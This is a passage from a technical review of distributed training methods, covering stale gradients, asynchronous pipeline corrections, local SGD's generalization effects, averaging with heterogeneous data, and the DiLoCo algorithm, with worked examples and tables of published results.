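The factor 1−m keeps the long-run step size the same for any m. In this rule the velocity is current and the gradient is old. Their alternative, shifted momentum, gives each worker its own velocity, so that both are equally old:

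v(t+1) = m v(t−τ) − η(1−m) g(w(t−τ))

Solving the stability equations for both rules gives the following upper limits on ηa.

| Delay (τ) | No momentum | Ordinary momentum, m = 0.9 | Shifted momentum, m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 38 | 38 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 0.048 | 0.041 | 0.061 |

Without delay, momentum allows a learning rate 19 times as high as is possible without momentum, because averaging cancels rapid swings from one side of the minimum to the other. A delay of one update removes this advantage, and at longer delays ordinary momentum lowers the maximum learning rate. Long delays make the swings slow, with each cycle taking about 130 updates at a delay of 32. A velocity with m = 0.9 averages over roughly the last ten gradients, which is too few to cancel such a slow swing but enough to delay the response further. With shifted momentum, each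 worker averages its own gradients, which are τ+1 updates apart. These gradients span much more of the swing, so those in opposite directions partly cancel.

Giladi and colleagues confirmed on a small digit classifier that increasing shifted momentum permits higher learning rates. On ImageNet with 32 simulated workers, shifted momentum gave an error of 25.4%, barely better than the 25.49% without momentum.

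### Which optimizers tolerated staleness in 2018

Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. RMSProp uses the same scaling, usually without momentum. Adagrad divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so its steps keep shrinking.

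In *Toward Understanding the Impact of Staleness in Distributed Machine Learning*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2018) compared these optimizers under simulated random delays. They trained an eight-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 until it reached 71% test accuracy. Even at the highest staleness setting, 16, SGD and Adagrad needed less than twice as many batches as without staleness. Adam, RMSProp and SGD with momentum needed far more, and some RMSProp runs never reached 71%. Staleness slowed deeper networks more than shallow ones, by up to sixfold, but had little effect on logistic regression, a convex problem.

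These results helped explain why earlier reports disagreed. Dai and colleagues pointed out that successful asynchronous systems such as DistBelief used SGD, whereas Chen and colleagues, who found synchronous training better, used RMSProp with momentum. But the 2018 experiments kept each optimizer's learning rate the same at every level of staleness, so some of the sensitivity to staleness may have come from poor tuning.

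Adam and RMSProp probably did worse partly because their scaling largely removes the gradient's size from the update. Near a minimum, SGD takes small steps because gradients are small, so a stale gradient does limited harm. Adam and RMSProp can still take nearly full-sized steps there in an outdated direction.

Dai and colleagues defined gradient coherence to measure how outdated a direction is. They take the inner product of the current gradient with each recent gradient that a delay could reach, divide it by the squared length of the current gradient, and keep the lowest value. Coherence is 1 if the gradient has not changed, and negative if a step along some recent gradient would raise the loss. They proved that asynchronous SGD converges if coherence stays positive and the learning rate is proportional to the coherence divided by the maximum staleness. In their networks, the related cosine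 similarity between gradients rose during training and was lower in deeper models. It turned negative only early on and at the longest lags, which fits the experience that asynchronous training goes better after a synchronous start. The theory covers only SGD and doesn't explain the difference between optimizers.

### Pipelines with a different delay in every layer

Most recent work on delay in language models concerns pipeline parallelism, which splits a model too large for one machine into stages of consecutive layers, each on its own machine. A batch passes forward through the stages, and error signals pass back through them to produce the gradients. Synchronous pipelines leave machines idle before each update while the last batches finish. In an asynchronous pipeline, each stage updates its weights as soon as it has a gradient and goes on to the next batch.

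In asynchronous pipeline training, the delay depends on the layer. With P stages and an update after every batch, stage i has a delay of P − i, because that many updates happen between its forward and backward pass. In an eight-stage pipeline, the first stage's gradients are seven updates late and the last stage's have no delay. By the backward pass, the first stage also no longer has the weights it used in the forward pass. If it combines an error signal from the old weights with the new weights, the resulting update is not the exact gradient at either. PipeDream, the standard asynchronous scheme, stores old copies of the weights to avoid this, but the correct gradient still arrives late.

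Jung, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, trace Adam's trouble with these delays to the way it adjusts the step size separately for each weight. This works well if each steep direction of the loss lies along a single weight. When steep directions are mixtures of many weights, Adam cannot damp them separately and oscillates, so an update that was right a few steps ago may now push the wrong way.

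Their remedy, basis rotation, estimates the steep directions from past gradients, rotates the coordinates to line up with them, applies Adam there and rotates the update back. On a 95-million-parameter model, the best earlier method they tested needed 4.24 times as many steps to reach a target loss with 32 stages as with one, while basis rotation needed 1.27 times as many. At 3 billion parameters, basis rotation reached the same training loss as the best asynchronous baseline in 81.7% fewer steps.

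Some evidence goes against this explanation. In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) measured how much stale updates differed from the fresh updates that would have replaced them. The difference was no larger for AdamW than for Muon, an optimizer that tolerated delay far better. Delaying only AdamW's momentum, while keeping its scaling current, caused almost all the damage. But they also found that SOAP, which also runs Adam in rotated coordinates, was robust to delay, as Jung and colleagues' account would predict.

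### Looking ahead with Nesterov momentum

Some corrections estimate where the weights will be when the gradient arrives. Nesterov's method, a 1983 variant of momentum, computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead in the direction of the last step. Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization*, used this look-ahead to compensate for delay. The look-ahead works only if the weights keep moving in roughly the same direction, so they raised the momentum from the usual 0.9 to 0.99. In practice they used NAdam, an existing version of Adam with Nesterov momentum.

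They trained a 134-million-parameter model with eight pipeline stages. On WikiText, the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 27.72 with their method, 99.48 with uncorrected PipeDream and 30.63 with synchronous training. Their method also did better than synchronous training at 1 billion parameters. But the synchronous runs used AdamW, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of delay from that of the optimizer. When Zmushko and colleagues used NAdam for both runs, a delay of one update raised the loss of a 360-million-parameter model by 0.043.

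The success of high momentum seems to contradict the older advice to reduce it. Zmushko and colleagues found that raising momentum consistently reduced the loss penalty of a one-update delay, with and without a look-ahead. They suggest that with high momentum the optimizer depends less on the newest gradient, which makes up 1% of the running average at m = 0.99. The older advice came mainly from image classifiers trained with SGD at longer or more variable delays, and the stability table above shows no harm from momentum at a delay of one. But these differences may not fully explain the contradiction, since Ajanthan and colleagues' first stage had a delay of seven, and nobody has a complete explanation. AdamW benefits less because very high momentum hurts it even without delay.

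### Error feedback, step by step

Zmushko and colleagues worked with a pipeline schedule called PipeDream-2BW, which updates the weights less often and so gives every layer the same delay of one update, however many stages there are. They added a correction called error feedback. Let u(t) be the change that the optimizer would subtract from the weights, computed from the gradient at w(t). Synchronous training applies u(t) immediately, while delayed training has only u(t−1). With error feedback, each update goes as follows:

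1. Start computing the gradient at the current weights w(t), for use in the next update.
2. Give the optimizer the gradient from w(t−1), which has now arrived, and obtain u(t−1).
3. Compare u(t−1) with u(t−2), the stale change that stood in for it one update ago.
4. Subtract u(t−1) from the weights, along with the error u(t−1) − u(t−2).
5. Store u(t−1) for the next comparison.

Together these steps give

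w(t+1) = w(t) − 2u(t−1) + u(t−2)

Suppose the last stale change moved a weight down by 3, and the gradient that has now arrived shows that 1 would have been right. The algorithm moves the weight down by 1 and takes back the excess 2, so the weight goes up by 1. If successive changes are equal, the correction is zero. Over a whole run, the corrections add up to counting the latest available change twice, with the second count standing in for the change that has not arrived yet. The correction is therefore a forecast that the missing change will resemble the latest one, and it works as long as successive changes are similar.

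The table gives validation losses for the 360-million-parameter model. Differences of about 0.001 are within the noise between runs.

| Optimizer | Synchronous | One-update delay | Delay with error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |
| NAdam | 2.651 | 2.694 | 2.703 |
| Adan | 2.641 | 2.651 | 2.653 |
| SOAP | 2.581 | 2.608 | 2.590 |
| Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |

Muon rescales the momentum of each weight matrix so that the update is about equally strong in all directions. Its loss rose by only 0.012 under delay, and error feedback removed more than half of that increase. AdamW's loss rose by 0.278, which error feedback cut to 0.028. On a 135-million-parameter model, smaller batches almost eliminated the gap between AdamW's delayed and synchronous runs, though partly by making the synchronous run worse. The best delayed run's loss was still more than 0.06 higher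 than that of the best synchronous run.

Delay-compensated SGD, an older correction, did not help. To estimate how the gradient has changed since the worker read the weights, it adds a term proportional to the squared gradient times the change in the weights. In these language models, gradients were around 0.00001 and weight changes around 0.001, so the term was negligible unless multiplied by a very large constant, and constants large enough to have an effect made training worse.

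Error feedback also wasn't enough for deep pipelines with unequal delays to match synchronous training. Under the original PipeDream schedule, the best combination of Muon, high momentum and error feedback matched synchronous training with four stages but was more than 0.03 worse with 16.

### The synchronous path or only the final loss

According to Jung and colleagues, delayed training would follow the synchronous path if Adam's updates barely changed over τ steps and gradient noise were small. Each delayed update would then be close to the current one, so the delayed and synchronous weights would stay close too. Basis rotation and high momentum both make updates steadier, but real gradients are noisy, and small differences can grow over a long run. Ajanthan and colleagues found that their method narrowed the distance between the weights used to compute a gradient and the weights it updated.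 That distance measures how outdated gradients are within one run, and it could be small even if the run ended far from a synchronous one.

Some methods don't try to follow the synchronous path. *FRESCO* (Lee and Lee, 2026) changes each update so that it leaves the layer's outputs unchanged for batches still in the pipeline. If X holds those batches' inputs to a layer, the method removes from the update Δ every component that acts on X, so that ΔX = 0. The error signals that come back later still fit the layer, even though its weights have changed. In deep pipelines this could block every update, so the method protects only the strongest directions in X. On a 95-million-parameter model with 32 stages, it matched the best baseline's final loss in 43% fewer steps, but the baselines did not include error feedback or basis rotation. Because the method discards parts of the update that synchronous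 training would apply, there is no reason to expect the same weights even when the loss is the same.

Another approach is to reduce staleness directly. In *Asynchronous stochastic gradient descent with decoupled backpropagation and layer-wise updates*, Fokam, Nazeer and colleagues (2024) apply each layer's gradient as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for the whole backward pass. They prove that training settles into a distribution centred on the local optima of ordinary training. A network has many such optima, and the proof doesn't establish that both methods reach the same one.

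In the largest test of a correction, Zmushko and colleagues trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens with Muon. The final loss was 1.906 with synchronous training, 1.911 with delay, and 1.906 with delay and error feedback. Both delayed runs lagged slightly behind the synchronous one early in training. Because the synchronous and corrected models reached the same final loss, they can be compared at matched loss. On eight benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, the synchronous model averaged 59.2% and the corrected one 58.8%. The largest difference was on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, where the synchronous model scored 59.0% and the corrected one 56.7%. Each method was run only once, so these differences are weak evidence that the models learned different solutions.

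Making training tolerant of delay may change a model more than the delay itself does. In the 360-million-parameter tests, switching from AdamW to Muon lowered the synchronous loss by 0.034, nearly three times as much as delay then raised Muon's loss. A developer who switches optimizers to train asynchronously changes training in two ways at once, and comparing the result with the old synchronous model cannot separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of the delay.

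## What local steps and averaging do to the solution

Local updates can change the solution in two unrelated ways, even though they involve no stale gradients. First, even if all workers draw on the same data, they train on different mini-batches, which spreads their copies of the weights apart and pushes training towards flatter regions of the loss. Second, if the workers' data differ, each copy moves towards the optimum for its own data, and the average of the copies can settle at a point that does not minimize the overall loss.

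### Higher test accuracy from local steps

Synchronous training on many workers produces very large batches. Networks trained on such batches often do worse on new data than networks trained on small ones, even when they fit the training data equally well. Lin, Patel and colleagues (2018) found in *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* that local SGD (local updates with SGD as the optimizer) could remove this disadvantage. Their best method, post-local SGD, trains synchronously for the first half of the run and switches to local steps when the learning rate first drops.

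The table shows their results as percent accuracy on test images, averaged over three runs. The small-batch runs used two workers and the others used 16, with 128 images per worker. All runs processed the same number of images, and the team tuned the learning rate of the synchronous runs.

| Network and dataset | Synchronous, batch of 256 | Synchronous, batch of 2,048 | Post-local, H = 16 | Post-local, H = 32 |
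|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.63 | 92.48 | 92.80 | 93.02 |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 94.41 | 94.36 | 94.43 | 94.58 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 95.89 | 95.43 | 95.94 | 95.76 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 68.84 | 68.17 | 69.24 | 69.38 |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-100 | 74.85 | 74.08 | 74.45 | 75.03 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.78 | 79.31 | 80.28 | 80.65 |

Post-local SGD improves accuracy over large-batch training by at most about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, where some gains are no larger than the spread between runs, and by up to 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it scored 76.18% against 75.87% for large-batch training at a combined batch of 4,096, but the difference was only 0.01 points at 8,192.

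Less frequent communication alone does not explain the gains. A synchronous run can also communicate an eighth as often if each worker computes its gradient on eight times as many images. When Lin and colleagues did this with ResNet-20 on 16 workers, accuracy fell to 76.3%, largely because the network received too few updates. Accuracy reached 92.0% when they enlarged the batch only from the point where post-local SGD would switch to local steps, compared with 92.9% for post-local SGD with H = 8.

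Lin and colleagues also compared the curvature of the solutions. On CIFAR-10, the Hessian of the post-local ResNet-20 had smaller top eigenvalues than that of the large-batch network, so it had reached a flatter minimum. They suggested that noise was responsible but left the theoretical analysis to others. With 16 workers, each local step uses a sixteenth of the combined batch, so its gradient has 16 times the variance.

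### How noise pushes the workers towards flat regions

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, worked out what the extra noise does late in training. They assume that the minima of a large network form a continuous surface along which the loss is equally low. On this surface the average gradient is zero, but mini-batch noise keeps the weights moving.

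A valley with two coordinates shows the effect. Let u be the position across the valley and v the position along it, with the loss

L = ½a(v)u²

The floor is at u = 0, and a(v) is the curvature across the valley, which varies along its length. The slope along the valley is ½a′(v)u², where a′(v) is the rate of change of the curvature. Noise pushes u to both sides of the floor, so u² is positive on average even though the displacements cancel. Each step therefore moves v by −½ηa′(v)u² on average, towards lower curvature. Gu and colleagues call this steady motion drift. The noise also has a component along the valley, which makes v wander at random, and they call this diffusion.

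Suppose K workers train on the same data. In synchronous training, averaging their gradients divides the variance of the noise by K. In local SGD, each worker is exposed to the full noise of its own small batch. If it trains alone for long enough, its average u² and its drift both become K times as large as in synchronous training. All the workers drift the same way, so averaging their weights preserves the stronger drift. Each worker's random wandering also has K times the variance, but averaging partly cancels it and divides the variance by K, so the diffusion is the same as in synchronous training.

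The workers need time to spread out, because every averaging brings them back together. For the valley above, the equation of Gu and colleagues makes the drift stronger than in synchronous training by a factor of

1 + (K−1)ψ(2ηaH), with ψ(x) = 1 − (1−e^(−x))/x

The function ψ rises from 0 for very short intervals to 1 for very long ones. With 16 workers, a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.5, the factor is about 1.7 at H = 10, 6.5 at H = 100 and 14.5 at H = 1,000.

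### Why the gain needs a small learning rate and long training

The drift is slow. The average u² is itself proportional to the learning rate η, so each step moves v by an amount proportional to η². A noticeable move therefore takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Gu and colleagues proved that local SGD and synchronous SGD, started from the same weights, stay close together for on the order of 1/η steps, so a short comparison would find no benefit.

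The learning rate has to be small because the theory describes workers that stay near the valley floor, and at a high learning rate many local steps carry them too far away. A lower learning rate η also calls for a longer synchronization interval H, because the extra drift depends on the product ηH and would vanish if η shrank while H stayed fixed.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet agree with these conditions. Gu and colleagues continued training from synchronous checkpoints, using the best learning rate for synchronous SGD. Local steps raised test accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 with H = 750, and by 0.3 points on ImageNet with H = 26. The gain disappeared at a learning rate of 1.6. Starting from random weights also worked if the learning rate was small and training was long, but local SGD did worse than synchronous SGD for the first few epochs.

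Gu and colleagues point out that stopping synchronous SGD early does not produce the same benefit as local SGD, even when it leaves a higher training loss. This suggests that local SGD does not help merely by training less completely, which can also reduce overfitting. Raising the learning rate of synchronous SGD did not produce the same benefit either. A higher rate strengthens both the drift and the diffusion, and the synchronous runs stayed about two points behind.

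The argument is weakest in the step from flatness to accuracy. Gu and colleagues hypothesize that stronger drift improves test accuracy, but acknowledge that their analysis does not prove it. In one supporting experiment, they weakened the diffusion by adding workers while keeping η, H and the number of steps fixed, and accuracy rose. But the runs with more workers also processed more data, which could have contributed to the gain. The theory covers plain SGD as well, and normalization layers and weight decay, both standard in modern training, violate its assumptions.

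### Lower accuracy on ImageNet

Gonzalez Ortiz, Frankle and colleagues (2021) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Trade-offs of Local SGD at Scale*. They trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, with 32 images per worker and learning-rate cuts after epochs 30, 60 and 80. Averaging every four to eight steps made runs with 32 or 64 workers about 1.75 to 2 times as fast. But accuracy on both training and validation images fell as they increased the number of workers or the number of steps between averages (H), and the loss depended mainly on the product of the two. Post-local SGD that switched to local steps at epoch 30 lost less accuracy than local SGD from the start, but still lost some.

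Synchronous training did not lose accuracy in these tests as the number of workers grew to 64, a combined batch of 2,048. The local steps therefore had no accuracy loss from large batches to fix, whereas Lin and colleagues had chosen settings where large batches did reduce accuracy.

The timing of the switch made a large difference. Just after the switch, training error was higher and validation error lower than in the synchronous run, as regularization should produce. The advantage then faded, and models that had switched early finished with lower accuracy. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues concluded that local steps help only in the short term and that switching late is always better. Gu and colleagues noticed in the published curves that switching at the second learning-rate cut gave higher validation accuracy than synchronous training.

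Gu and colleagues explain most of this with their own conditions. A switch at epoch 30 exposes the workers to a learning rate that is still high, while a very late switch leaves too few steps for the drift to matter. They also explain why the advantage usually vanished at the next learning-rate cut. The cut reduced η tenfold and left H unchanged, so ηH also fell tenfold. In their own runs, they reproduced the effect and prevented it by raising H after the cut.

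The learning rate may have hurt in another way. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues raised it in proportion to the number of workers, as is usual in synchronous training, but according to *On the Choice of Learning Rate for Local SGD*, such scaling rules degrade local SGD because its gradient estimate has a bias that depends on the learning rate.

These explanations are plausible, and they reconcile the two sets of results. The benefit still looks small on larger tasks, since Gu and colleagues gained only 0.3 points on ImageNet after tuning H for accuracy. In practice, developers choose H to suit the network connection, and that value may not give the best accuracy.

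### Gradient alignment

Taking steps one after another has a further effect, which Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, derived without assuming that training is near a minimum. Suppose a worker takes one step on mini-batch i, with gradient g_i, and then one on mini-batch j. It computes the second gradient at w − ηg_i, where, to a first approximation, it equals

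g_j − ηA_j g_i

Here A_j is the Hessian of the loss on mini-batch j. If both orders are equally likely, the extra term averages to −(η/2)∇(g_i·g_j), where g_i·g_j is the inner product of the two gradients. The worker subtracts η times its gradient, so this term moves the weights in the direction that increases the inner product. This biases SGD towards regions where a step that helps with one mini-batch also helps with the other. Such a step may also help with new data.

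A synchronous step computes both gradients at the same weights, so this term is missing. Local SGD restores it, but only between mini-batches on the same worker, because no worker computes a gradient after a step on another's data. The term is therefore stronger in local SGD than in large-batch training, but weaker than on a single machine taking many small-batch steps.

Other methods can supply the same kind of regularization. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images in every batch, which removes the mini-batch noise. With more steps, gradient clipping and an explicit regularization term, the network reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. So synchronous and local training could differ in their implicit bias and still reach the same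 accuracy if a developer adjusts the explicit regularization.

### Where averaged training settles when the data differ

So far, all the workers have had the same data. If their data differ, local steps can move the point where training settles, even without noise. Suppose worker 1 has the loss ½w², with curvature 1 and its optimum at 0, and worker 2 has the loss 2(w−1)², with curvature 4 and its optimum at 1. Their gradients are w and 4(w−1). At the joint optimum the gradients sum to zero, so w = 0.8. This is closer to worker 2's optimum because worker 2's loss rises more steeply.

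With a learning rate of 0.1, each local step multiplies worker 1's distance from its optimum by 0.9 and worker 2's by 0.6. If both start a round at w, then after H steps they are at

w₁ = 0.9^H w

w₂ = 1 + 0.6^H (w−1)

Training settles where the average of w₁ and w₂ equals the starting point w. Solving for w gives

w = (1−0.6^H) / [(1−0.9^H) + (1−0.6^H)]

| H | Settling point | Average loss there | Distance from it left after one round |
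|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.001% |

With H = 1, each worker's update scales with the curvature of its loss, and the updates cancel at the joint optimum. With H = 100, both workers nearly reach their own optima before averaging, so the result is the midpoint, and it no longer matters that worker 2's loss is four times as steep. The table also shows that with more local steps, each round brings training much closer to the point where it settles, but that point is a worse solution.

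Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, proved that this happens in general. When workers take more than one local step per round, averaged training can settle at a point that does not minimize the total loss, even if every worker computes exact gradients on all its data. The same is true of FedProx, a variant that penalizes workers for moving far from the shared weights.

The shift disappears if the workers share an optimum, because a worker that starts there stays there. In the example, it also disappears if the two curvatures are equal, because the joint optimum is then the midpoint anyway. Pathak and Wainwright consider a shared optimum unrealistic when workers hold different data. A network large enough to fit every worker's data exactly could have a shared optimum, but language models do not usually fit their training text exactly. Shuffling the text among the workers is a simpler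 remedy, because it gives them nearly the same expected loss.

A lower learning rate reduces the shift. For quadratic losses, *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) found that the settling point depends on η(H−1), up to smaller terms. In the example with H = 10, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the settling point from 0.60 to 0.78. Each round then makes less progress, so it makes sense to start with a high rate and lower it later. *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (Charles and Konečný, 2020) proposes a way to do this automatically.

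### Why outer momentum does not remove the shift

Slow momentum, which applies momentum after each averaging, recovered some of the accuracy lost in Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum. In the two-worker example, however, outer momentum does not change where training settles.

The outer gradient is the shared weights before the local steps minus the average of the workers' weights after them:

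G(w) = ½[(1−0.9^H)w + (1−0.6^H)(w−1)]

An outer optimizer with momentum m and learning rate α keeps a velocity v and updates

v ← mv + G(w)

w ← w − αv

If training has settled, w has stopped changing, so v must be zero. The first line then reduces to G(w) = 0, the same condition as without momentum. The settling point is therefore still 0.60 at H = 10, whatever the values of m and α. Nesterov momentum doesn't move it either, because the look-ahead it adds is proportional to v and so is also zero. The values of m and α and the choice of Nesterov momentum affect how fast training approaches this point and whether it reaches it.

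Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, explain this with a surrogate loss. They prove that, for quadratic losses, one round of local training equals, on average, one step of the outer optimizer on this surrogate, which differs from the real loss and depends on the workers' learning rate and number of steps. In the example with H = 10, the surrogate has curvatures of about 0.65 and 0.99 where the real losses have 1 and 4. Because the surrogate's curvatures are more alike, the outer optimizer converges faster. A better outer optimizer finds the surrogate's minimum more efficiently, but it does not change where that minimum is.

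Correcting the local steps changes where training settles. SCAFFOLD, a variant of federated averaging, adds to each worker's gradient the average gradient minus the worker's own. At w = 0.8 the two gradients are 0.8 and −0.8 and their average is zero, so the corrections are −0.8 and 0.8. Both corrected gradients are then zero, and the workers stay at the joint optimum for any H.

Dandi and colleagues proved that SCAFFOLD also aligns gradients between workers, which plain averaging does not. They built a related method, FedGA, with adjustable alignment strength, and compared it with plain averaging and SCAFFOLD on handwritten characters with 47 workers. When each worker held examples of only one character class, plain averaging reached 82.9% test accuracy, SCAFFOLD 84.7% and FedGA 86.0%. When the data was shuffled, they reached 88.3%, 88.6% and 88.7%. The corrections helped more when the workers'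 data differed, but they recovered only part of the accuracy lost by not shuffling. The test does not separate the benefit of better alignment from the benefit of settling at a better point.

### Averaging only among neighbours

When workers average only with their neighbours, as in the scheme of Lian and colleagues, their copies of the model never fully match. Zhu, He and colleagues (2023) showed in *Decentralized SGD and Average-direction SAM are Asymptotically Equivalent* that these differences steer training toward flat regions of the loss, much as the differences between workers do in local SGD.

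The simplest case has one weight and two workers, at a distance d on either side of their average w. The average moves by the mean of the two gradients, which is approximately

L′(w) + ½L‴(w)d²

The third derivative L‴ is the rate at which the curvature changes, so the second term pushes the average towards lower curvature. Minimizing L + ½L″d² with d held fixed, which penalizes curvature, would produce the same step. With many weights and workers, training approximately minimizes the average loss over random points around w, scattered as widely as the workers' copies. This is a form of sharpness-aware minimization that averages over all directions instead of looking for the worst nearby point, as the original method does, and it needs no extra gradient computation.

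Zhu and colleagues also found that this penalty does not shrink as the combined batch grows, although the noise in synchronous SGD does. Neighbour averaging should therefore have its greatest advantage at large batch sizes. They tested this with 16 workers on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. At a combined batch of 8,192, neighbour averaging could beat synchronous training on validation images, although both methods fitted nearly all the training images. The loss around its solutions also looked flatter when plotted. But they tested only image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, and they caution that decentralization will not always improve generalization.

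The equivalence is approximate and describes the average step when the copies are close together, because the neglected terms grow with the cube of the copies' distance from their average. It also assumes that the loss has four continuous derivatives, which is not strictly true for networks built from ReLU units, including standard versions of the classifiers in these tests. If the loss is quadratic, the effect is zero because the curvature is the same everywhere. Sparser connections between the copies spread them farther apart, which strengthens the penalty but slows training. If the learning rate is low enough, the copies move closer together during training and the penalty weakens.

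The proof also assumes that all workers have the same expected Hessian. If their data differ, neighbour averaging can shift the point where they settle, just as local steps do. For example, if the two workers with optima at 0 and 1 follow Lian and colleagues' scheme at a learning rate of 0.1, they settle at about 0.69 and 0.83, which average 0.76 instead of 0.80.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes DiLoCo's exact averaging for language models, so that workers keep slightly different weights. In some versions, workers average only in random pairs. On models of up to about a billion parameters, training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's or nearly the same. The paper also shows that, in a simplified setting, the mean squared distance between two workers' weights is at most 2η²σ²HF, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the gradients.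 F is 1 for DiLoCo and more than 2 if workers average only in pairs.

If Zhu and colleagues' result applied to these models, the wider spread would mean a stronger preference for flat regions, but training progress alone cannot confirm this. The measured distances between workers followed the order that the bound predicts but did not match the methods' ranking by training performance, so distance alone is a poor guide to how the spread affects a language model.

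## DiLoCo: many local steps, then one shared update

DiLoCo alternates many local AdamW steps with a single step of an outer optimizer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed it for training language models across clusters that have fast internal links but slow links between them. Each cluster acts as one worker. Machines within a cluster exchange gradients at every step, but the clusters communicate only once every few hundred steps.

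### The algorithm

The workers begin with the same shared weights w and a velocity v of zero. Each round then has five steps:

1. Every worker i copies the shared weights, so w_i = w.
2. Every worker takes H steps of AdamW on its own data, changing only w_i.
3. The workers average their total changes to get the outer gradient, G = average of (w − w_i).
4. The outer optimizer updates its velocity: v ← mv + G.
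5. It then updates the shared weights: w ← w − α(mv + G).

The last two steps apply Nesterov momentum, with outer learning rate α and momentum m. Douillard and colleagues settled on H = 500, α = 0.7 and m = 0.9.

Suppose one of the shared weights is 1.00, and after the first round two workers have moved it to 0.90 and 0.94. The outer gradient and the velocity are both 0.08. The outer step is 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.08), or about 0.106, which takes the shared weight to 0.894, farther than either worker moved it. Plain averaging would have given 0.92. If the workers kept moving by the same amount every round, the outer step would grow to seven times their average change.

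A larger synchronization interval H reduces communication but lets the copies drift further apart. The outer learning rate α scales the shared step, and m determines how much earlier rounds contribute to it. With α = 1 and m = 0, the method reduces to federated averaging. The AdamW learning rate scales the local steps, so as it falls during training, the outer gradients shrink too. Douillard and colleagues found no benefit in also lowering α. Each worker keeps its own AdamW running averages from round to round, because sharing them brought no significant improvement and would triple the data sent.

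DiLoCo with H = 1 still differs from ordinary AdamW training, because each worker scales its gradient separately before the averaging and the outer optimizer adds its own momentum to AdamW's. When Charles and colleagues tried values of H from 1 to 300, H = 1 gave the worst loss. They point out that the outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function. The surrogate loss that describes local training on quadratic problems therefore may not exist for a language model.

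### Communication saved at H = 100

A model with 10 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, has a 20-gigabyte gradient. Over 100 steps, synchronous training exchanges 100 of these gradients between the clusters, or 2,000 gigabytes. DiLoCo with H = 100 exchanges one outer gradient of the same size, which is 99% less data.

DiLoCo reduces the required network speed by less than it reduces how often machines communicate. Charles and colleagues simulated training a 10-billion-parameter model. To keep the machines computing half the time, synchronous training needed a link of 105 gigabits a second, while DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 1.4. To keep them computing 95% of the time, the figures were 222 and 23, only a tenfold reduction, because DiLoCo sends everything in one burst and the workers are idle until it arrives.

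Standard DiLoCo is synchronous, even though workers train independently for many steps. No worker can start a new round until the average is ready, so fast workers wait for slow ones. No gradients are stale, because every worker starts each round from the current shared weights. Asynchronous variants remove the wait but make the outer gradients stale.

### The first results

Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model for 24,000 steps, then continued with DiLoCo on eight workers for 128 rounds of 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better). Synchronous training with the same compute reached 15.30 with a batch eight times the usual size and the same number of steps, and 14.72 with the usual batch and eight times as many steps. The paper lists only one AdamW learning rate, so the large-batch run may have used a rate that didn't suit it.

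In this test, the workers trained on different clusters of similar text. When the team shuffled the text across workers instead, perplexity was 15.08, so training on different clusters did no visible harm. This is surprising, because local steps on different data can shift the point where training settles. The falling learning rate may explain the result, since smaller local steps cause a smaller shift.

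Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (*OpenDiLoCo*, 2024) built an open-source version of DiLoCo and trained a model of the same size. Eight workers eventually produced a stronger model than one, but early on they used compute less efficiently than synchronous training, so a short comparison would make DiLoCo look worse than it is.

### Streaming DiLoCo and a small delay

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, addressed both the burst and the idle time. They divided the network into fragments of three layers and synchronized the fragments at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the workers synchronize the first at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still gets 100 local steps between synchronizations. In a 24-layer model, this makes the largest burst eight times smaller.

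To avoid waiting, the workers carry on training while a fragment's outer gradient is in transit. When the average arrives, a few local steps later, each worker applies the outer step to the fragment's last shared weights. It then mixes the result with its own current weights:

new weights = a × local weights + (1 − a) × shared weights

With a = 0, the worker discards the local updates it made to that fragment during the transfer, while with a = 0.5 it keeps half of them, but the workers' weights then differ slightly after the combination.

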